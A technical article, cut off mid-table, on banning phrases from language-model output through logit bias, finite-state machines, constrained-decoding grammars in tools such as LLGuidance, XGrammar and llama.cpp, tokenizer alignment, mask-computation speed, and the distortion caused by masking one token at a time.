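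The generated text is the place to check whether a bias works, because the log probabilities that OpenAI returns with each answer no longer include the bias. They did when Latitude experimented with GPT-3, which made the effect easy to see. A post in *Logit_bias not working as expected*, another forum thread, attributes the change to a paper on stealing part of a production language model. Someone who checks the log probabilities today could conclude that a working bias does nothing.

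### A test on eight articles

Schmalbach wanted to make AI-written articles sound more human. He compiled a list of words that AI text overuses, converted them to token numbers, and had DeepSeek V4 Flash edit eight complete AI-written articles through OpenRouter. He told it to keep every fact, name, number, qualification and conclusion. The model edited each article twice with otherwise identical settings, once without a bias and once with a bias of −8 on every listed token. He restricted the requests to one host, Cloudflare, after confirming that it applied the bias.

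The originals contained 264 of the watched words, and the versions edited with the bias contained 180, a drop of 32%. He gives no count for the versions edited without the bias, so some of the drop could come from the editing itself. That part is probably small, since the versions edited without the bias shared an average of 98.2% of their five-word sequences with the originals, compared with 89.6% for those edited with it.

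A bias of −8 divides a token's odds by almost 3,000, yet it removed only a third of the words, probably because the model was mostly copying. When the next word is in the article to be edited, a model can easily give it a probability of 0.9999, which a bias of −8 lowers only to 0.77. Schmalbach also found in separate tests that going from −4 to −12 did not consistently remove more words. This fits the explanation less well, but those tests may have been too small to show a trend. A model that writes from scratch usually has more alternatives at each step, so the same bias would probably remove a larger share of the words.

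The bias also caused some errors. In one article, it removed the word "appears", which turned a guarded observation into an assertion, and it changed an entity. In another, it changed "That detail matters because" to "That details why" and made several other awkward substitutions. A review of the writing rated three of the eight biased versions better than the originals, four no worse and one worse. Schmalbach then rejected every version that had changed the meaning or made the prose worse, which left seven of the eight unbiased versions and six of the eight biased ones.

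A difference of one article is no evidence that the bias lowers quality. With six passes out of eight, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%, and each article was run only once per setting, on one model. The two individual errors are more informative than the totals. Both are what one would expect from a method that penalises a word whether or not the sentence needs it. His separate test of a word list in the prompt, discussed again under output quality, also damaged some articles.

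At a bias of −100, all the watched words disappeared, but the model then repeated the same text until it reached the output limit. Each forced substitute becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so a few bad choices can lead to more, and repetition especially tends to sustain itself. Operators who use strong biases should therefore limit output length and check for loops. vLLM's `repetition_detection` setting ends generation once a sequence of tokens has repeated a given number of times.

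## Building a finite-state machine or grammar that rejects a phrase

A finite-state machine reads characters, so unlike a bad-words list, it catches a banned phrase however the model splits it into tokens. Its current state records how much of a banned phrase the text ends with, and each new character extends that partial match, shortens it or completes the phrase. Software then has to convert the machine into a mask over tokens, which the next section covers.

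### A machine for one phrase

A deterministic finite-state machine has five parts: a finite set of states *Q*, an alphabet Σ of symbols, a starting state *q*<sub>0</sub>, a set *F* of accepting states, and a transition function δ. For every state and symbol, δ gives exactly one next state. The machine accepts a text if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state.

If the banned phrase is "aab", four states are enough:

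| Current state | Next is "a" | Next is "b" | Next is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| no progress | "a" | no progress | no progress |
| "a" | "aa" | no progress | no progress |
| "aa" | "aa" | rejected | no progress |
| rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Every state except "rejected" is accepting. No transition leads out of "rejected", because a text that contains "aab" still contains it whatever follows.

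If the banned phrase is "aab", the text "aaab" takes the machine from "no progress" to "a", then to "aa". The third "a" leaves it at "aa" because the text still ends in "aa", and the "b" moves it to "rejected". A program that started from scratch whenever a character didn't fit would discard the first two characters at the third "a" and miss the phrase.

In general, the state is the length of the longest ending of the text that is also a beginning of the phrase. Donald Knuth, James Morris and Vaughan Pratt published an efficient way to keep track of this in 1977. For each state *k*, it first computes a fallback *f*(*k*), the length of the longest shorter beginning of the phrase that the first *k* characters also end with. If *p*<sub>*k*+1</sub> is the character the phrase needs next, the transitions are

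$$\delta(k, c) = \begin{cases} k+1 & \text{if } c = p_{k+1} \\ 0 & \text{if } c \neq p_{k+1} \text{ and } k = 0 \\ \delta(f(k), c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For "aab", *f*(1) is 0 and *f*(2) is 1, since "aa" ends with the phrase's first letter. In state 2, the next letter of the phrase is "b". If the machine reads an "a" instead, it follows state 1's transition for "a", which leads to state 2, so it stays where it was. Computing all the fallbacks takes time proportional to the length of the phrase.

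### Many phrases at once

Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick showed in 1975 how to combine the machines for many phrases into one, so a sampler with a thousand banned phrases doesn't have to run a thousand machines side by side. The combined machine has one state for each distinct beginning of a phrase, including the empty one, so it has at most one more state than the total number of characters in the list. A thousand phrases of 20 characters each need at most 20,001 states, and fewer if some of them start the same way.

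The fallbacks can now lead from one entry into another. Suppose the list contains "rich tapestry of cultures" and "tapestry of life", and the model is writing "a rich tapestry of life". After "a rich tapestry of ", the machine is 17 characters into the longer entry, but the next letter is "l", which doesn't fit "cultures". The next-longest ending of the text that begins an entry is "tapestry of ", so the machine falls back to that state, reads the "l" there and rejects the text at the final "e".

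One entry can also appear inside another. If the list has both "cat" and "scatter", the machine must reject at "scat", so the construction marks a state as rejecting when the text it represents ends with a complete entry. For a ban, this makes the longer entry redundant, so a list that contains "testament to" doesn't need "a testament to the". Ignoring capitals adds no states, because the machine can treat "T" and "t" as the same symbol.

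### Reversing a pattern

Entries with gaps or alternatives, like the regexes described earlier, need a more general method. A program first builds a machine that accepts every text containing a match, then takes its complement by swapping the accepting and rejecting states. For "aab", the machine that finds the phrase accepts only in the fourth state of the table, so the machine that bans it rejects only in that state.

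Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states works only on a deterministic machine, and the usual translation of a regex produces a nondeterministic one, which can be in several states at once. Such a machine accepts a text if any of the states it ends in is accepting, so a text that leaves it in both kinds of state is still accepted after the swap. The program therefore has to make the machine deterministic first, by replacing each possible combination of states with a single state. A machine with *n* states has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, and some patterns need nearly all of them.

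The regex `a.{9}b`, which matches an "a" and a "b" with exactly nine characters between them, is one of the bad cases. A deterministic machine has to track which of the last ten characters were "a", because any of them could be ten places before a "b". It needs a separate state for each of the 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. Changing the gap to 19 characters makes the regex only one character longer but raises the number of states to more than a million.

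Patterns with exact distances cause this explosion, but few real entries need them. A list of plain strings never causes it, since the Aho-Corasick machine is deterministic from the start. The pattern for "It's not X, it's Y" avoids it because the gap can be any length up to 80 characters. If the text contains several openings of the construction, the latest one stays valid longest, so the machine needs little more than one counter that runs to 80.

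Some software never builds the whole machine. LLGuidance, a constrained-decoding library that Microsoft Research developed between 2023 and 2025, works out each state when the text first reaches it. It uses derivatives of regular expressions. The derivative of an expression with respect to "a" describes what the rest of the text must look like after an "a". The rules cover negation, written `~`, and intersection, written `&`:

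$$d(a, \mathord{\sim}R) = \mathord{\sim}d(a, R) \qquad d(a, R \mathbin{\&} Q) = d(a, R) \mathbin{\&} d(a, Q)$$

Here are the derivatives for the ban on "aab" as the text grows to "aaab", where `.` stands for any character:

```
(start)   ~( .*aab.* )
a         ~( .*aab.* | ab.* )
aa        ~( .*aab.* | ab.* | b.* )
aaa       ~( .*aab.* | ab.* | b.* )
aaab      ~( .* )
```

The expressions after "aa" and "aaa" are identical, so they are the same state. The last expression rules out every text, so it is the rejected state. The algebra therefore produces the four states in the table without a separate determinization or swap. A pattern with a million possible states is also less of a problem, because one text visits at most one new state per character, although the library examines some additional states when it tests which tokens could come next.

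### Where a ban takes effect

A ban on its own blocks nothing before the last character of a phrase, because until then the model can still write a different character and stay within the rule. If "rich tapestry" is banned, the machine allows "rich tapestr" and blocks only the "y". A mask over tokens acts slightly earlier, blocking whichever token would complete the phrase. Either way, the ban acts as late as a bad-words list does. The machine can't act earlier because it has no information about what the model is likely to write. Ctrl-G, discussed again under distortion, adds an estimate of that.

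Word boundaries make this worse. If the ban covers "cat" as a whole word, the machine can't reject it until the next character, so it permits "cat" and then blocks a space, a full stop or the end of the text. The model has to add a letter, a digit or an underscore, and may write "cats" or "category" instead. If the reply hits its length limit right after "cat", the banned word stays in the output. When few longer words begin with the banned word, it's better to drop the closing boundary and accept some false matches.

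Combining a ban with a required format causes a different problem. Suppose an order form accepts only two suppliers, "Acme Ltd" and "Acorn Inc", and the ban covers "Acorn". If the software checks the format and the ban separately at each character, both checks allow an "o" after "Ac", and then an "r". After "Acor", the format requires an "n" and the ban forbids it, so the model reaches a dead end with no legal character left.

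The remedy is to combine the two machines into their intersection before generation starts. Each state of the combined machine pairs one state from the format with one from the ban, and it accepts only if both do. A program then works backwards from the accepting states and deletes every state that cannot reach one. In the example, "Aco" leads only to "Acorn Inc", so the program deletes the state after "Aco", and the machine blocks the "o" as soon as the text reads "Ac". If the program also deletes the starting state, no text can satisfy both rules, and the operator finds out before the model writes anything.

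The number of states in the combined machine can be as high as the product of the two machines' state counts. A format with 30 states and a banlist with 20,001 give at most about 600,000 combined states, although a text that follows the format usually reaches only a small fraction of them. Software that computes states on demand doesn't have the complete machine to search, so it has to check separately whether each new state can still lead to an acceptable text.

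### Formats with nesting

Some formats are beyond any finite-state machine. JSON, the usual format for passing data between programs, lets lists contain lists to any depth, and a machine would need a new state for each level. A context-free grammar can describe such formats. It consists of the characters themselves, a set of names for pieces of text, a starting name, and rules for replacing a name with a sequence of characters and other names. The following rule describes an "x" inside any number of matching brackets:

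```
value ::= "x" | "(" value ")"
```

Applying a phrase ban to a grammar is always possible. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eli Shamir proved in 1961 that the intersection of a context-free grammar and a finite-state machine is again context-free. Their construction has to deal with phrases that start in one piece of text and end in the next, for instance when one piece ends in "aa" and its neighbour begins with "b". It therefore splits each name into several versions. The version *A*<sub>*p,q*</sub> stands for any text that fits *A* and takes the ban's machine from state *p* to state *q*. A rule that replaces *A* with *B* followed by *C* becomes

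$$A_{p,q} \to B_{p,r}\, C_{r,q} \quad \text{for every state } r$$

*C* has to begin in the state where *B* ends. For "rich tapestry", the machine has 13 states besides the rejected one, so each rule of this kind becomes up to 13³ = 2,197 rules. Many of these are useless, and a program can delete them much as it deletes the dead ends above.

Running the grammar's parser and the ban's machine in parallel, and allowing only what both allow, is far simpler. That guarantees a text without the phrase, but the model can still get stuck. For example, a company might ban "description" because its model overuses the word, while the JSON format requires a field called "description". No valid output exists, and the model gets stuck at the final "n", which the grammar requires and the ban forbids. A ban on a JSON document should usually apply only to the text inside the fields.

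A context-free grammar can't always be negated, because the complement of a context-free language need not be context-free. For example, no context-free grammar describes exactly the texts made of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, because it can match the a's to the b's or the b's to the c's but not both. A context-free grammar can describe all other texts, since finding one mismatch is enough, but negating it would require a context-free grammar for the original set. Tovey-Walsh raised this problem in a mailing-list discussion of Invisible XML, a notation for describing text formats, and suggested that negation should be safe if it applied only to a grammar's terminals, its basic units of text.

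A finite-state machine cannot track unlimited nesting, but banning a phrase does not require it to. A finite-state machine can recognise text that contains a given phrase or regex match, so one can also be built to recognise all text that does not, however deeply nested the surrounding format is. The limit only matters for bans on things that are themselves nested, such as any passage of valid program code.

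### What the tools accept

A Python programmer would probably write the ban as `^(?!.*rich tapestry).*$`. The part in brackets is a negative lookahead, which tests the text ahead without consuming it. LLGuidance doesn't support lookaheads, and neither does the constrained-decoding library XGrammar, according to XGrammar's *Lark Grammar*. XGrammar also rejects `\b`, so patterns with word boundaries need rewriting. These are the alternatives:

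| Tool | Negation | Intersection | Ban on a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLGuidance | `~` on a regex | `&` | with `~` |
| XGrammar | single characters and tokens | none documented | `excludes` |
| llama.cpp's own grammars | single characters and tokens | none documented | write out the states |

LLGuidance added the `~` and `&` operators fairly recently. A 2025 guide still listed them as planned, but version 1.7.6 accepts them. XGrammar's documentation describes its grammar notation as compatible with LLGuidance's but doesn't mention either operator, so a ban written with them may fail in XGrammar.

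XGrammar has the shortest way to ban a plain string. Its `TagDispatch` feature, which XGrammar's *EBNF Grammar* documents, lets a model write free text until a trigger such as a tool-call tag appears, and `excludes` lists strings that the free text must not contain. If the operator lists no triggers, the whole output is free text and only the ban remains:

```python
import xgrammar as xgr

grammar = '''root ::= TagDispatch(
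    excludes=("rich tapestry", "Rich tapestry"))'''
info = xgr.TokenizerInfo.from_huggingface(tokenizer)
compiled = xgr.GrammarCompiler(info).compile_grammar(grammar)

for text in ("a rich history", "a rich tapestry"):
    print(xgr.GrammarMatcher(compiled).accept_string(text))
```

`tokenizer` is the model's own tokenizer, loaded with the Transformers library. The loop should print `True` for the history and `False` for the tapestry. The strings have to match exactly, so each capitalization needs its own entry. If the grammar includes triggers, the ban doesn't apply to what follows them, so the phrase can still appear in the arguments of a tool call.

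llama.cpp's own grammar format can exclude a character but not a string, according to llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide*. It can still express a ban if the grammar has one rule for each state of the machine. This script writes the rules for any phrase made of letters and spaces:

```python
def next_state(phrase, k, c):
    text = phrase[:k] + c
    while not phrase.startswith(text):
        text = text[1:]
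    return len(text)

def ban(phrase):
    chars = sorted(set(phrase))
    rules = ["root ::= s0"]
    for k in range(len(phrase)):
        options = [""]
        for c in chars:
            n = next_state(phrase, k, c)
            if n < len(phrase):
                options.append(f'"{c}" s{n}')
        options.append("[^" + "".join(chars) + "] s0")
        rules.append(f"s{k} ::= " + " | ".join(options))
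    return "\n".join(rules)
```

The function `next_state` finds the longest ending that begins the phrase by trying each in turn, which is slower than the method of Knuth, Morris and Pratt but short and quick enough for one phrase. For "aab" the script produces

```
root ::= s0
s0 ::=  | "a" s1 | "b" s0 | [^ab] s0
s1 ::=  | "a" s2 | "b" s0 | [^ab] s0
s2 ::=  | "a" s2 | [^ab] s0
```

The empty option at the start of each rule lets the text end there. The rule `s2` bans the phrase by having no option for "b". llama.cpp uses the same idea for rules that accept any text up to a given string. A change titled *common/peg : refactor until gbnf grammar generation* made the program derive these rules from an Aho-Corasick machine, which also handles several strings at once.

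An ordinary regex can also reject a phrase, because every finite-state machine has an equivalent regex. For "aab" it is `(a?b|a*[^ab])*a*`, which allows at most one "a" directly before each "b". This should work in any tool that accepts plain regexes, such as Outlines, a Python library that compiles them into finite-state machines. For a phrase of normal length, the regex is too long to write or check by hand.

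JSON Schema, the standard way to describe a JSON format, has a `not` keyword that can express a phrase ban, but llama.cpp doesn't support it and silently skips unsupported keywords. If a schema uses `not` to forbid "rich tapestry" in a summary, llama.cpp therefore produces well-formed summaries without enforcing the ban or reporting an error. The Python script that converts schemas into grammars on the command line does print warnings, so it's worth running the schema through it once.

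llama.cpp can also run LLGuidance grammars if the operator compiles it with that option, which requires the Rust compiler. llama.cpp then passes any grammar that starts with `%llguidance` to the library. All three tools can match single special tokens as well. A grammar can therefore allow anything up to the marker that ends a model's hidden reasoning and apply the ban only to the answer.

### Banning a phrase inside a JSON field

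Suppose a program expects a JSON object with one field, "summary", and the summary must not contain "rich tapestry". This can be written in LLGuidance as

```
%llguidance {}
start: "{\"summary\": " SUMMARY "}"
SUMMARY: /"([^"\\\x00-\x1F\x7F]|\\["\\n])*"/ & ~/.*[Rr]ich( |\\n)+tapestry.*/
```

The regex before the `&` describes a JSON string, and the one after the `~` describes any text that contains the phrase. The name `SUMMARY` has to be in capitals because LLGuidance compiles capitalized definitions into regexes and treats lowercase ones as grammar rules. The ban applies only to the field's value, so naming the field "rich tapestry" wouldn't cause a dead end.

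Most of the difficulty comes from JSON's escapes, the codes for characters that can't appear directly in a string. A line break is a backslash followed by "n". If the model puts a line break between "rich" and "tapestry", the raw text is `rich\ntapestry`. A pattern that allows only spaces between the words would miss this, so the ban uses `( |\\n)+` there.

JSON also permits a numeric escape for any character. The code `\u0079` stands for "y", so `rich tapestr\u0079` passes a ban on the raw text and becomes the banned phrase when the receiving program decodes it. LLGuidance's standard rule for JSON strings allows these escapes. A model would hardly ever write `\u0079` when a normal "y" is available, but once the mask has removed the "y", the backslash is one of the characters still allowed. The grammar above prevents this by permitting only three escapes, for quotation marks, backslashes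 and line breaks. This limits the output very little, because JSON strings can contain accented letters and emoji directly.

The grammar that llama.cpp's own converter generates for one schema has the same gap. The schema defines the fields "key_facts" and "question_answers" and also allows fields with other names. To prevent duplicates, the grammar accepts another name only if it differs from the defined names at some letter or continues past their end. It treats a backslash as different from "k", so `\u006bey_facts` passes and decodes to "key_facts". The grammar also blocks names that the schema permits, such as "key", because it has no option for a name that stops partway through a defined one.

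Neither error shows up when someone tests the grammar only with the forbidden name and a few unrelated names. A better set of test strings includes the phrase cut off at different points, the phrase with a repeated beginning (as in "aaab"), every capitalization, a line break in place of each space, and a numeric escape for at least one letter. llama.cpp's `test-gbnf-validator` program checks strings against a grammar without running a model, as does `accept_string` in XGrammar.

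## Fitting the ban to the tokenizer, and its cost in speed

A finite-state machine reads characters, but the sampler adds whole tokens. A token can begin before the banned phrase, end after it or cover only a piece of it. To build a mask, a program has to run each candidate token's characters through the machine and block any token that leaves the machine in the rejected state.

Suppose the ban is again on "aab" and the vocabulary has only five tokens, "a", "b", "aa", "ab" and "ba". This is where each token takes the machine:

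| Current state | a | b | aa | ab | ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no progress | "a" | no progress | "aa" | no progress | "a" |
| "a" | "aa" | no progress | "aa" | rejected | "a" |
| "aa" | "aa" | rejected | "aa" | rejected | rejected |

With no progress toward the phrase, the mask allows all five tokens. After "a", it blocks only "ab". After "aa", it allows only "a" and "aa". It blocks "b" and "ba" because the "b" would complete the phrase, and "ab" because it would add a third "a" and then complete the phrase.

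In the last row, both remaining tokens leave the machine at "aa", so the model has to keep writing "a" until it ends the text or reaches the length limit. A real vocabulary nearly always has tokens that lead out of such a state, such as a space, but a required format can forbid them. If a field accepts only 0s and 1s and the ban covers "110", a model that has written "11" must fill the rest of the field with 1s.

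### Translating tokens into characters

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give a general way to build such a table for any vocabulary. They describe the conversion of tokens to text as a finite-state transducer, a machine that writes output as it reads input, with one loop for each token. The loop for "ab" writes "a" as it leaves the starting state, then reads the token "ab" and writes "b" as it returns. Tokens that begin with the same characters can share the first part of their loops.

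The next step is composition, which feeds the transducer's output into the ban's machine. If *T* is the transducer, *A* is the ban's machine and *w* is a sequence of tokens, the combined machine *A′* satisfies

$$A'(w) = A(T(w))$$

The combined machine reads tokens directly and accepts a sequence exactly when the ban accepts the text it spells. The table above shows this machine for "aab". The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, and the ban's machine depends only on the phrases, so an operator who switches models can keep the ban and replace the transducer.

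The combined machine can get large, because each state needs a transition for every token it allows, and a ban allows nearly all of them. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the 13 usable states for "rich tapestry" need about 1.7 million transitions. Koo and colleagues met the same problem with patterns that match almost any character, and solved it by letting one transition stand for a stored set of tokens.

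### One phrase, several spellings

A bad-words list compares token numbers, so it catches only the token sequences on the list. In the small vocabulary, "aab" can be split into "a" and "ab", "aa" and "b", or three single letters. A string of *n* characters can be split in up to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways, or 4,096 for "rich tapestry", although most of these would need pieces that the vocabulary doesn't contain.

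A tokenizer always picks the same spelling for a given text, called the canonical spelling. Moskal, Nori and colleagues write in *LLGuidance* that it typically cuts the text into words, splits each word into single bytes, and then merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. If the small tokenizer merges "ab" first, then "ba", then "aa", the canonical spelling of "aab" is "a" and "ab". Models learn almost entirely from canonical spellings and mostly write them, so a bad-words list works most of the time.

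But the ban makes the other spellings more likely. Suppose that after "a rich", a model gives " tapestry" a probability of 0.9 and " tap" a probability of 0.001. Blocking " tapestry" raises " tap" to 0.01. If "estry" then follows almost every time, the phrase still appears in about one case in a hundred.

A phrase can get past the list even in canonical text. The small tokenizer splits "baab" into "ba" and "ab", so the first "a" of "aab" shares a token with the "b" before it. A list of all three spellings of "aab" would miss it, because none of them matches that sequence.

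Forbidding tokens that cross the edge of a word or phrase can change which text scores highest. In an example from Koo and colleagues, a model can write `foo(123)` or `bar(456)`, each with two possible sequences of tokens. The two sequences for `foo(123)` score 0.4 and 0.2, and those for `bar(456)` score 0.3 and 0.1. The sequences that score 0.4 and 0.1 contain tokens that run across a bracket. If the program forbids such tokens, `bar(456)` wins by 0.3 to 0.2, although `foo(123)` scored higher without the restriction.

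Checking the decoded text catches every spelling of a banned phrase without restricting how the model spells anything else, because all spellings of a text contain the same characters and lead the machine to the same state. After "a rich", the program allows " tap" and then blocks "estry". The model then has to finish the word some other way, one of the distortions covered in the next section.

XGrammar offers both kinds of ban under similar names. In XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage*, the format `any_text` has a list called `excludes` for strings, and `any_tokens` has a list called `exclude_tokens` for single tokens. A phrase belongs in the first. The model servers vLLM and SGLang accept these formats as part of a request, according to MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), so an operator can ban a phrase without writing a grammar:

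```json
"response_format": {
  "type": "structural_tag",
  "format": {
    "type": "any_text",
    "excludes": ["rich tapestry", "Rich tapestry"]
  }
}
```

To exempt a model's hidden reasoning, the operator can put an unrestricted part before this one in a `sequence`.

### Characters split between tokens

In UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes, "é" takes two bytes and most emoji take four. Some tokens contain only part of a character, so a model can write the first byte of "é" in one step and the second in the next. A program that decodes the text between those steps finds an incomplete character. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Yongmin Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced some wrongly rejected texts to a component that required every character to fit inside one token.

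The solution is to run the machine on bytes, as LLGuidance does. The word "café" then becomes the five bytes 63, 61, 66, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal. If the model writes "é" as two tokens, the ban blocks only A9. By then C3 is already in the text and must be followed by a second byte to make a valid character, so the model may write "cafè" or "cafê" instead.

Unicode can also encode "é" as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two forms look identical on screen but consist of different bytes, so the banlist needs both.

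### Ways to compute the mask

The mask depends only on the text so far, so the processor can compute it while the graphics card computes the logits. If the mask is ready first, the ban adds almost no time. Moskal and colleagues put the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per step, depending on the model's speed and the number of simultaneous requests and processor cores. Checking every token separately can take longer than that, especially as vocabularies grow. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,145 tokens, about twice as many as Llama 3's.

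The overview in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) shows that engines differ mainly in when they do this work. Outlines computes the allowed tokens for every state before generation starts, so each step is then a lookup. This can take a lot of memory. A mask for Llama 3 with one bit per token takes 16 kilobytes, so the banlist of 1,000 phrases and 20,001 states from the previous section would need about 320 megabytes for its masks. The character machine needs only about 20 megabytes, even as a full table with a next state for every possible byte.

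LLGuidance computes each mask on demand. It stores the vocabulary as a prefix tree, in which "aa" and "ab" branch off from "a", and "ba" from "b". In the state "aa" of the example, the search allows "a", then goes down a level, where it allows "aa" and blocks "ab". It then blocks "b" and skips everything below it, including "ba".

Skipping helps most when a rule forbids nearly everything. A ban leaves almost every token allowed, so the search has to visit almost the whole tree. On an AMD EPYC 7V13 server processor, LLGuidance needs about 13 clock cycles for each point in the tree, which at 3 gigahertz comes to at least 0.6 milliseconds for Llama 3's vocabulary. To save time, the library divides the vocabulary into slices, such as all tokens of up to ten ordinary characters, and stores a mask for each. If the rule allows a whole slice, the library copies the stored mask instead of searching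 that part of the tree.

LLGuidance's published statistics cover about two million masks from MaskBench, a benchmark of JSON schemas:

| Share of vocabulary allowed | Slices used | Share of masks | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | no | 44.6% | 28 µs |
| 2% to 85% | no | 1.1% | 576 µs |
| over 85% | no | 0.5% | 1,577 µs |
| over 85% | yes | 53.8% | 61 µs |

A ban belongs in one of the last two rows, which differ greatly in speed. The library's test for whether a rule allows a whole slice can ignore excluded strings only if their length is limited. A phrase ban written with `~` excludes every text that contains the phrase, however long, so each mask probably takes about 1.6 milliseconds, 26 times as long as in the sliced case.

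XGrammar caches which tokens each grammar state always allows, which it never allows, and which depend on the wider context. It tests only the last group during generation. *XGrammar-2* (Linzhang Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) can instead compute a state's mask when the text first reaches that state. This should suit a ban on plain strings, where the state alone determines the mask. Ordinary text keeps returning to the same few states, so the cache would soon hold nearly every mask needed.

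Two other methods reduce the search itself. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, compress the vocabulary before generation. This made constrained generation up to 75 times faster with several requests at once. On the hardest grammars, it still took about 1.2 to 2 times as long as unconstrained generation. Yongmin Li and colleagues compute all possible masks in advance and select one with a single pass over the parser's stack, its record of open brackets and other unfinished structure. Selecting a mask takes about 2.5 microseconds regardless of vocabulary size. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, preparation took 28 seconds and 3 gibibytes of memory for an average JSON schema, and 78 minutes and 255 gibibytes for SQL.

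The sampler can enforce a ban without a mask by drawing a token first and checking only that one. If the token completes a banned phrase, the sampler sets that token's probability to zero and draws again, which gives the same probabilities as a mask. Moskal and colleagues describe this method but reject it for enforcing formats, because the model can't start its next step until the sampler finds a valid token, and that could take thousands of draws. Under a ban, the first draw nearly always passes. The method still needs care with truncation, since top-p may have removed every alternative to the banned token.

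### Measured speeds

The published measurements use very different constraints and computers. In both 2026 papers by teams led by someone named Li, the engines ran on a single processor thread.

| Engine | Constraint | Processor | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLGuidance | JSON schemas | Intel Xeon Gold 6348 | not reported | 73 µs |
| LLGuidance | Java code | Intel Xeon Gold 6348 | not reported | 1,352 µs |
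| LLGuidance 1.2.0 | tool calls, OpenAI's format | AMD EPYC 9654 | not reported | about 250 µs |
| LLGuidance 1.2.0 | tool calls, Llama's format | AMD EPYC 9654 | not reported | over 1,000 µs |
| XGrammar | JSON schemas | Intel Xeon Gold 6348 | not reported | 26,258 µs |
| XGrammar | Java code | Intel Xeon Gold 6348 | not reported | 309,514 µs |
| XGrammar-2 | JSON schemas | AMD EPYC 9654 | 5.4 ms | 126 µs |
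| Outlines 0.0.34 | one JSON schema | unnamed workstation | tens of seconds | tens of µs |

The Xeon figures come from Yongmin Li and colleagues and use the Llama 3 tokenizer. The EPYC figures come from Linzhang Li and colleagues, and the Outlines figures from Koo and colleagues, who tested a version from 2024. Yongmin Li's team left Outlines out of their test because it was too slow for so many samples. They report memory use only for their own method, so the three engines here have no comparable figure.

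The two XGrammar results for JSON differ by a factor of about 200, although both teams took their schemas from the same family of benchmarks. The versions differ, and *XGrammar-2* tests its own engine. A few very hard schemas can also dominate an average. Moskal and colleagues found that XGrammar computed half of its masks in under 8 microseconds but sometimes needed tens or hundreds of milliseconds. LLGuidance's results for JSON are more consistent. Its developers measured about 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds of preparation. These figures don't predict the speed of a ban very well, because a JSON schema often leaves only a few tokens to choose from.

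### Long banlists

The time per token should hardly depend on the number of phrases, because an Aho-Corasick machine takes one step per character however many phrases it holds, and the search covers the same vocabulary. Very long lists could slow the machine somewhat if its table no longer fits in the processor's fast memory. A bad-words list that compares every entry with the latest tokens gets slower with each entry. The preparation work grows with the total length of the phrases, and indexing every state in advance multiplies that work by the size of the vocabulary.

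Software written only for bans on plain strings could avoid most of the search. A token that completes a phrase either contains the whole phrase, in which case the program can block it permanently, or starts with exactly the characters that an unfinished phrase still needs. After "rich tapestr", the program could go straight to "y" in the prefix tree and block every token that starts with it. The work would then depend on how many phrases are close to completion, and usually none are.

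The nearest published measurement to a long banlist comes from Linzhang Li and colleagues, who timed how long XGrammar-2 takes to prepare a machine that watches for tool-call tags in free text. They compared its built-in `TagDispatch` feature with a grammar that spells out every state of the same machine. The tags averaged 20 characters, and the processor was the EPYC 9654:

| Tags | States | Grammar with every state | `TagDispatch` |
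|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 1.0 s | 0.19 s |
| 20 | 207 | 3.4 s | 0.49 s |
| 50 | 487 | 7.4 s | 0.87 s |
| 100 | 952 | 15.5 s | 2.0 s |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tags. The test used tags rather than bans, and no more than 100 of them, but at the same rate 1,000 banned phrases would take about 20 seconds with the built-in feature and more than two and a half minutes with a written-out grammar. That is acceptable for a banlist that a server loads once, but not for one that changes with every request. None of the benchmarks above measures the time per token with a long banlist, but an operator can do so by running the same few hundred prompts with and without the list and comparing tokens per second.

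### Batches and speculative decoding

Servers usually generate text for many requests at once. The graphics card handles a batch almost as quickly as a single request, but each request needs its own mask. At 1.6 milliseconds per mask, a batch of 128 needs about 200 milliseconds of processor time at every step, which takes just over 6 milliseconds if 32 cores share the work evenly. At 61 microseconds per mask, one core could do the same work in about 8 milliseconds. Requests with the same banlist can also share cached masks when they are in the same state.

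Linzhang Li and colleagues measured the effect with tool calls on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. With Llama 3.1 8B and one request at a time, the old XGrammar produced 83 tokens per second and XGrammar-2 produced 96. With 128 requests at once, they produced totals of 738 and 1,938 tokens per second. An engine that seems fast enough with one user can therefore be the bottleneck on a busy server. The effect is strongest with small models because the processor has less time to finish the mask. Generation with XGrammar-2 took at most 6% longer than generation without constraints.

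Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks together. Koo and colleagues point out that both models need the mask. Without it, the small model wastes drafts on banned phrases that the large one rejects, and the large model can introduce a banned token when it replaces part of a draft. The machine that enforces the ban also has to return to an earlier state whenever the large model rejects a token, which is easy with a finite-state machine because the program only has to remember one state number for each drafted token.

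The small model sometimes drafts a tree of alternatives. According to MLC, XGrammar-2 can compute the masks for all the branches in one pass while the graphics card checks the draft. Backtracking, covered later, takes more time because the model has to regenerate the deleted text.

Support for bans under speculative decoding is still incomplete. vLLM rejects any request that combines speculative decoding with a logit bias or min-p. An operator who bans " suddenly" with a bias of −100, to get around the gap in vLLM's bad-words list, must therefore either turn off speculative decoding or replace the bias with a string ban through XGrammar.

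## Why masking one token at a time distorts the text, and how to correct it

Local masking removes forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest without looking ahead. Even a fast mask therefore acts only after the model has begun a sentence whose natural ending is forbidden, and the model has to finish it another way. Exact conditioning instead samples only from complete texts that obey the ban, in proportion to the model's probabilities for them.

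### How masking shifts the odds

Suppose the ban covers "above a whisper", and a model has two ways to continue a story. Opening A, "Her voice was barely above a", has a probability of 0.6. The next word is "whisper" 90% of the time and otherwise a word like "murmur". Opening B, "She spoke so softly that", has a probability of 0.4 and never leads to the phrase.

| Sentence | No ban | Local masking | Exact conditioning |
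|---|---|---|---|
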